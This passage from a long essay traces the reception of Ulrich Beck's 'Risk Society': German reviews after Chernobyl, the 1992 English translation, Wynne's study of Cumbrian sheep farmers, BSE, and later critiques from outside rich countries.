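The talk of expropriation is less convincing, and Beck himself calls the comparison crooked. People never had a sense for radiation, so they could not lose one. Typhoid bacteria in clear well water were just as imperceptible long before the atomic age. People who depend on others for information can also still judge for themselves. If Hohenemser and Renn are right, the public in most Western countries used largely accurate news reports to form a fairly accurate idea of how badly fallout had hit them.

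Beck might reply that this was luck. He writes that if Chernobyl was an example of failed information policy, he dreaded the successful kind. The essay's strongest argument is that if a government made all the limits agree, it would also hide the fact that somebody had chosen them. The dispute over whether the limit for milk should be 500 or 20 becquerels hurt public confidence, but it showed people buying milk that the limit was a decision.

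Beck's claim about "the others" goes too far. He writes that nuclear dangers are "non-selective" and ignore the differences between rich and poor, town and country, nations and military blocs. But the 116,000 people the Soviet authorities evacuated from around the reactor received an average dose of 0.16 sieverts, roughly 170 times what the average West German could expect over fifty years. Parts of Bavaria got at least twenty times as much cesium as Hamburg, and contamination of milk differed greatly between two shores of one lake. Some people also gained, and Beck himself mentions the makers of Geiger counters, dried milk and frozen food.

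Politicians also found new "others". Beck told Zielcke in 2011 that Franz Josef Strauß, the conservative premier of Bavaria, had given a "downright ingenious" answer by treating Chernobyl as a communist catastrophe, which implied that Western reactors were safe. The narrower claim, that neither a border nor an army could keep the cloud out, does hold. Elsewhere in the essay Beck writes only that even the rich and powerful are not safe from such dangers, and there would be little to object to if he had claimed no more than that.

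### Why the book sold

In their introduction to the English edition, the sociologists Scott Lash and Brian Wynne write that the German book sold about 60,000 copies in five years. They add that very few postwar works of social science had sold as well, and that most of those were textbooks. According to Metzler, the first printing sold quickly, a second followed in 1987, and the book had reached its 19th printing by 2010.

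The case that Chernobyl caused the book's success rests mainly on timing. Beck (1991), in *Politik in der Risikogesellschaft*, recalls that when he tried out the term "risk society" in 1984, people generally shook their heads. Seven years later, people were using it without quotation marks, and some accused him of taking somebody else's word because it would sell. But in 1984 he was trying the term out in conversation, and it might have caught on without the accident once people could read what he meant by it in the book.

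West Germans were also worried about industrial hazards long before 1986, so a book on the subject had a ready audience. Geyer, in *Sites of Modernity—Places of Risk*, calls it quite accidental that the term "risk society" appeared in the same year as the accident. Protesters had been presenting nuclear power as a new kind of danger since the early 1970s, and the argument had spread to chemical waste, asbestos and the acid rain that people blamed for the dying forests. In Beck's own 1991 account, the ecology movement forced these issues into public view during the 1970s and early 1980s. To everyone's surprise, he wrote, it won, and most citizens came to rank the environment above unemployment.

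In November 1986 a chemical warehouse near Basel caught fire, and the water used to fight the fire washed pesticides into the Rhine. Beck names Basel alongside Chernobyl as a danger that had seemed far away and was now close to home. The fire can't have started the book's success, since one of its first reviewers had already praised it lavishly in October. But it probably prolonged the interest, and it was much harder to blame on communism than Chernobyl was.

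Metzler attributes the book's success to an earlier loss of faith in growth. Since the 1950s West Germans had widely regarded growth and technical progress as the foundation of a good society. That belief weakened after the boom ended, and as Geyer points out, two oil crises had brought recession and unemployment. This explanation has the advantage of covering the whole book, including the long middle part on individualization, which is not about nuclear power but could offer a good deal to readers with insecure jobs or broken marriages.

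The writing must also have helped. Lash and Wynne call the style personal and essayistic, and the German text quite accessible. They describe Beck as a *Schriftsteller*, a writer as well as a scholar, who contributed regularly to the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. The book was also cheap, at 20 marks for nearly 400 pages.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Chernobyl would have helped any book about nuclear danger, so it cannot explain on its own why readers chose this one. Nor can style and a general loss of faith in progress explain why the word became popular when it did. Most likely, the accident drew attention to a book that would have found a respectable readership anyway, though the size of that readership is guesswork. A five-year sales total does not show whether sales jumped after Chernobyl, after Basel or after a prominent review, and no sales figure shows whether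 people bought the book for the chapters on risk or the chapters on marriage.

### The German reviews

Rainer Erd reviewed the book in the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, reading it as an analysis of how risk society was replacing class society. Metzler reports that Erd ranked it as a "standard work of postwar sociology" less than six months after Chernobyl, before sociologists had had much chance to test its claims.

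In January 1987, the trade union monthly that would soon publish Beck's essay ran Wolfgang Lecher's review of the book, *Buchbesprechung*. Lecher admired the analysis but thought its remedies looked weak compared with the dangers. Beck wanted independent courts and media, citizens' groups, counter-experts and a right for employees to criticize their own firm's technology, which unions should defend as they defend the right to strike. Lecher thought most of this was already familiar. The objection is fair, and Beck did not really answer it when he ended his essay in the next issue with the same proposal. Still, a legislature could at least give engineers the right to report dangers they see at work.

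The sociologist Karl Otto Hondrich argued in *Der Spiegel* in May 1987 that the book was optimistic, contrary to first appearances. He saw it as still a plan for progress, because the treadmill of the risk society could turn only forwards. Metzler agrees, and the text supports them, since Beck wants more criticism within science and industry, not less science or industry. Many readers, however, noticed only the book's warnings. Beck later listed the complaints he had received: some people found the term "risk society" too tame, some too apocalyptic (he sums up their objection as "after the lobster, the catastrophe please"), and others scolded him for being a social democrat.

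Professional sociologists were less enthusiastic. Esser objected that Beck overlooked the many people who deal with everyday shortages, and remarked that these people had less to do with risks they knew from the media. Chernobyl makes this harder to maintain. People did learn of the danger through the media, but the contamination was then in their milk, and families short of money could least afford to pour it away. Metzler cites Esser's review and a 1988 review by Hans Joas for two further criticisms: some sociologists were less willing than Beck to give up science's claim to truth, and they thought his concept of politics left out power. The second criticism fits the dispute over milk quite well, since Beck explains why limits are decisions but says less about who gets to make them.

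The most hostile review came from the Marxist left. MSZ's *RISIKO!* (1988) calls the book a guaranteed sales success and a load of rubbish. Its serious argument is that the word "risk" presents harm people already suffer as something that merely might happen, while "modernization" hides who is doing the harm. MSZ reasons that if production were simply meant to supply people with goods, preventing dangerous side effects would be part of the job, but firms that produce for profit accept the damage. Beck writes that in a highly specialized economy everyone is both cause and effect, so causes dissolve into general complicity. In MSZ's view, this repeats the excuse of politicians who present their decisions as unavoidable.

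The review also attacks Beck's argument that classes are disappearing. Beck concedes that income gaps and the basic conditions of wage labor have hardly changed, but he defines a class as a group whose members recognize one another, help one another and marry among themselves. MSZ objects that, under this definition, capitalists would no longer be a class once they cared more about profit than about one another.

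Much of this is convincing. In Beck's own example, a Brazilian minister boasted of importing pollution, so the government knew what it was accepting, and "side effect" is too mild a term for that. But profit does not explain the Chernobyl accident, which had made the book famous. The reactor belonged to a state without private shareholders, and Hohenemser and Renn attribute the disaster to major design flaws and management errors. A theory that blames industrial modernity in general can at least cover both Bhopal and Chernobyl, even if it explains each less precisely.

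Sociologists took up the book despite these objections. The German Sociological Association held its 1990 congress under a title that Lash and Wynne translate as "The Modernization of Modernization?" and read as an oblique reference to Beck. The allusion was to his concept of reflexive modernization rather than to hazards such as fallout or smog.

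## The 1992 English translation and its uptake

Sage published *Risk Society* in English in 1992, in a translation by Mark Ritter, who had also translated the sociologist Georg Simmel. In their introduction, Lash and Wynne call Ritter's work "heroic" because Beck's essayistic style made the book immensely difficult to translate. The book appeared in the series Theory, Culture & Society, alongside books on tourism, the body and postmodern cinema, so many English-speaking readers probably came to know Beck as a theorist of modern culture rather than as a writer on pollution.

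The 1992 English edition omits the Chernobyl preface and goes straight from the introduction to Beck's main preface. Perhaps a text dated May 1986 seemed stale by then, but it still comes first in the recently reissued Czech edition, *Riziková společnost* (Beck, 2025).

The Czech translation, made from the 1986 German text, differs from the English in smaller ways in the main preface. In the Czech, Beck wants to understand the meaning recent history has given the prefix "post", especially in the Federal Republic of Germany. The English omits the reference to West Germany, which makes the claim look more general. It also uses "reflexive modernization" where the Czech has, roughly, "modernization in relation to itself".

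Beck also used the new edition to correct himself, though in chapter endnotes that are easy to miss. At the end of the first chapter he sums up the driving force of class society as "I am hungry!" and that of risk society as "I am afraid!", and he doubts whether fear can hold a political movement together. Workers could organize as a class, but if everybody is a victim, people may look away or find a scapegoat. In an added note he calls this argument "incomplete" because it leaves out how conflicts over risk can become political. In another note he refers readers to his later books for "more sophisticated distinctions" between the risks of industrial society and those of risk society.

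### What Lash and Wynne told English readers

Lash and Wynne presented Beck as a counterpart to the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who had just published *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) and *Modernity and Self-Identity* (1991). Giddens also wrote about risk, trust and people who have to compose their own life stories. Lash and Wynne found the parallel remarkable because the two had mostly worked independently, with Giddens starting from general social theory and Beck from the study of institutions. Their agreement is some evidence that they had identified something real, though Wynne soon argued that they also shared a blind spot.

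Lash and Wynne also use the introduction to attack expert risk assessment. If risk means the probability of physical harm, they argue, technical experts decide what the discussion is about. Yet this probability depends partly on how well the responsible organizations behave. A reactor becomes more dangerous, for instance, if nobody enforces the maintenance rules. They conclude that the primary risk for most people is having to depend on institutions whose workings they cannot see.

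Their first example concerns British farm workers who complained that herbicides were damaging their health. The government asked its Pesticides Advisory Committee to investigate. The committee, made up largely of toxicologists, consulted the laboratory literature and concluded that there was no risk. The workers returned with a thicker dossier of medical cases, which the committee dismissed as anecdotal. When public objections forced the committee to look again, it repeated that the herbicides were safe, provided that manufacturers produced them correctly, since small variations in the process could create dioxins, and that workers used them correctly.

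The farm workers were the experts on how people actually used the herbicide. Instructions were often illegible or lost, the right spraying equipment unavailable, and protective clothing inadequate. People in a hurry to finish frequently ignored the weather. One farmers' representative called the official assumptions "Cloud-cuckoo-land from behind the laboratory bench". None of this proves that the herbicide caused the illnesses, which would require a comparison with people who had not been spraying. But the workers had asked about conditions on farms, and the committee's answer was about laboratory conditions.

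### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The other example is about Chernobyl, so English readers did read about the accident. Rain had washed radioactive cesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Wynne told the full story in a 1996 chapter, "May the Sheep Safely Graze?", later published in Spanish as *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?* (Wynne, 2004).

In June 1986 the British government banned the movement and sale of sheep in the affected areas. Hill farmers earn almost their whole income by selling lambs from midsummer on, and their valley pastures cannot feed the unsold animals for long. The minister reassured them the ban would last only three weeks. Sheep lose half of the cesium in their bodies in about 20 days, and scientists expected the soil to bind the cesium that rain washed off the grass, so the animals would take in no more. Cesium does behave this way in the alkaline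 clay soils where scientists had made most of their observations, but in the acid soils of the hills it stays mobile, and plants take it up through their roots and the sheep eat it again. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

Farmers could soon sell dye-marked sheep, but at a loss. Scientists advised them to wait a little longer for a release, which never came, and those who waited had to pay for extra feed.

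Within three months the restricted area had shrunk to a crescent directly downwind of the Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had scattered cesium over the same hills. Some farmers suspected that the contamination was old and that Chernobyl had given the authorities a convenient excuse. Scientists answered by comparing cesium 137 with cesium 134, which decays much faster and is therefore relatively scarce in old material. The ratio of cesium 137 to cesium 134 was about 2 to 1 in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about 12 to 1 in typical Sellafield emissions. The scientists announced, without expressing any uncertainty, that the cesium came from Chernobyl. They later admitted that typically only half of it did, and attributed the rest to Sellafield and nuclear weapons tests.

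The farmers were therefore partly right about the source. They were more clearly right about sheep. When experts suggested straw to make up for the lost grass, one farmer had never heard of a sheep that would eat it. Researchers also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading bentonite, a type of clay, on the pasture would reduce contamination. The farmers said that hill sheep do badly in pens, so the results would be worthless. The researchers abandoned the experiment a few months later without ever acknowledging the criticism.

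### Wynne's objection

Wynne argues that Beck and Giddens write as if people outside the expert institutions knew nothing useful. In Beck's own book, the parents of children with pseudo-croup fought the authorities with measurements and limit values. The Cumbrian farmers knew things they had not learned from scientists.

Wynne also thinks that many people distrusted expert institutions all along and kept quiet because they depended on them. Beck, by contrast, implies that people trusted science until its hazards got out of hand and then felt betrayed, while in Giddens's early account they simply took experts on trust. In one study Wynne cites, most people living near hazardous British chemical plants said they would go to the company first for information, but also ranked it as the least trustworthy source. Residents near Sellafield were already reporting an excess of childhood leukemia in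 the 1970s, but officials denied it and the health authority refused to release its data. After a television documentary in 1983, an official inquiry confirmed the excess, though it could not identify a cause, and people then routinely described the inquiry as having discovered the excess.

The farmers were ambivalent too. Many had relatives and friends at Sellafield, and some families worked there part-time, so accusing the plant meant accusing people they knew. In an earlier study, Wynne attributes their ambivalence to these overlapping loyalties. One farmer compared believing the scientists to accepting a doctor's injection, because you can't very well argue.

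Beck's claim that victims depend on experts holds for the hazard itself. Farmers could not sense the cesium in a lamb or tell which reactor it came from, and Wynne writes that they recognized this. But though they needed other people's instruments, they could still contribute knowledge that physicists usually lack, such as whether penned sheep behave like sheep on a hill.

The historical objection is more serious, because Beck's argument depends on a change over time. Research by Ian Welsh, which Wynne cites, suggests that people already distrusted the nuclear industry in its first years. If so, the later change was mainly that they said so in public. But silence is poor evidence of either trust or distrust. Most of Wynne's cases concern people living near a nuclear plant or a chemical works, who had particular reasons to be suspicious. Many people elsewhere may have had no opinion.

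It is also doubtful that the farmers were laypeople. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans re-examine the case and separate people who know enough to contribute to a field from those who know only enough to discuss it with specialists. By that test, a hill farmer is an expert on hill sheep, though an uncertified one. The researchers should have asked the farmers about pens and pasture, but the farmers' suspicion of Sellafield, however reasonable, was not expertise on isotopes. Collins and Evans note that their theory sometimes supports more public involvement and sometimes less, which seems more useful than a general defense of lay knowledge.

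### Giddens, Rustin and the question of capital

Beck, Giddens and Lash set out their differences in *Reflexive Modernization* (1994). Lash complained that the other two concentrated on experts and formal institutions and neglected local culture. Wynne largely agrees with Lash, but he credits Beck and Giddens with beginning to take laypeople's responses seriously. Giddens, for example, now argued that people have to choose actively which experts to trust. The publisher had reprinted the book three times by 2000, according to *Bücher und deren Übersetzungen*, the University of Munich's list of Beck's books and their translations.

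Michael Rustin reviewed the English edition in the American left-wing magazine *Dissent* under the title *Incomplete Modernity* (Rustin, 1994). He particularly admired Beck's distinction between "industrial" and "modern". Industrial society promised equality and open argument but kept large exceptions. Women were born into a dependent role, much as people were once born into their rank under feudalism. Voters chose a "monarch for a term" and then accepted most of what the monarch decided. Scientists relied on doubt among themselves but expected the public to believe them. On this reading, reflexive modernization means that people start to claim the original promise in all these areas.

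Rustin objects that Beck writes as if reason were driving the change, when capital is. Companies decide which technologies to develop, markets have moved into the family and public services, and Beck hardly mentions the property rights on which all this rests. Rustin approves of the citizens' groups, courts and critical media in which Beck puts his hopes, but doubts that they can replace the weakened unions and mass parties. He adds that the theory has an awkward implication, that Margaret Thatcher's campaign against the unions and the welfare state was a modernizing movement, since it too asserted individual rights against old collective institutions.

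Rustin's argument is a stronger version of the Marxist criticism Beck had met in Germany, because it keeps most of Beck's description and disputes only the cause. It is equally hard to apply to Chernobyl, which had no shareholders. But it helps explain why a profitable hazard can continue for years after critics have exposed it, which is hard to explain if knowledge matters most.

### BSE and the spread of the term

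British readers soon had a case of their own in BSE, or mad cow disease, a brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other animals. In *Considering Risk*, Burgess, Wardman and Mythen treat the crisis of the 1990s as a model case for Beck's theory. Industrial farming seemed to have produced a disease that scientists did not understand, and government, science and the farming industry were too close to one another. Officials kept saying that British beef was safe while public trust in them fell, and it then turned out that people could catch the disease.

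The BSE crisis fits Beck's account of side effects very well, but it is less clear that it tests his theory. Burgess and colleagues add that, in Beck's terms, whether officials really managed BSE as badly as it later appeared is not the main issue. This position is convenient for the theory, because the crisis then supports it whether the officials were incompetent or unlucky.

Many sociologists remained unenthusiastic. Burgess and colleagues explain that grand theories of history had gone out of fashion, and that Beck seemed to be telling specialists in class and inequality that their subject mattered less than it used to. Some readers also found his mixture of high theory and remarks on divorce rates disorienting. Burgess and colleagues attribute part of the resistance to "lazy misinterpretation", though they are hardly neutral, since they were introducing a journal issue devoted to Beck.

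Authors in risk research journals routinely cite Beck. Specialists in risk communication had long assumed that the public misperceived risks and needed more information. Burgess and colleagues partly credit sociological critics such as Beck with changing this view. But Mythen (2018), in *The Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, thinks that Beck influenced risk research less than expected. Both can be true if researchers cite Beck's book without using its theory. Burgess and colleagues suspect something similar of general readers, and compare the book to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, whose main message many people may have endorsed without reading it all.

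By the time Beck died in January 2015, the book had tens of thousands of academic citations. Burgess and colleagues also report that references in Google's Ngram viewer rose from 1987 into the new millennium, but this tool counts words in scanned books, so it measures use of the phrase better than engagement with the argument. The number of translations is uncertain. Suhrkamp, Beck's German publisher, gives a figure of over thirty languages on its catalog page for a later book, *World Risk Society*. Yet its list of rights sold covers only 21, as does the University of Munich's list, which also mentions a Vietnamese edition in preparation. Korean and Danish editions appeared in 1997, after the English one, and a French edition did not appear until 2001.

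### Does the theory hold outside rich countries?

In 2010, Culver and colleagues at the Rachel Carson Center, an environmental research institute in Munich, met Beck to discuss how well his theory had lasted. One of them, Stefania Gallini, had just arrived from Bogotá and found it rather bizarre to discuss risk society in one of the safest cities on earth. In Bogotá, pedestrians can fall into sewers because people steal the manhole covers for scrap, and kidnappers march people from one cash machine to the next. These everyday dangers don't look much like side effects of too much production.

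Agnes Kneitz argues that Beck's theory assumes a Western individual, whereas Chinese citizens tolerate some risks more readily and accept collective responses. Her evidence is thin and includes half an hour of watching traffic outside a Chinese campus. Beck told the group that the Chinese state was itself looking for social movements to help implement environmental policy. Kneitz is more convincing when she argues that many societies still find the older hazards more pressing.

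Diana Mincyte uses the example of Eastern Europe after communism, where people worried about berries from the Chernobyl zone and clothes made with poisonous chemicals while inflation wiped out their savings and their jobs disappeared. Mincyte suggests that talk of risk drew attention to what people bought and away from the new economy that was making them insecure. This essay is the most damaging of the group to Beck's argument because it concerns the region closest to Chernobyl, and even there the distribution of wealth may have mattered more than risk.

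Beck had partly allowed for this in 1986, when he wrote that material need still came first in much of the Third World. He later made a bolder claim, telling the group that global risks leave countries with the choice to "cooperate or fail". Heike Egner doubts that countries agree on what failure would be. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany turned firmly against nuclear power, while France, the United States and even Japan took a more moderate view.

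In August 2026 the journal *Sociological Theory* published Hatice Oğuz Özgür's article *Rethinking Risk Society from the Global South*. Oğuz Özgür accepts that Beck gives a powerful account of hazards that cross borders, but argues that his universal language cannot explain why people in colonial and postcolonial settings face such different risks, or how others shift risks onto them. "Global South" here means a position in unequal power relations rather than a fixed region. Beck's pages on Bhopal and Villa Parisi describe this shifting of risks, so the objection applies less to his examples than to the general theory he drew from them.
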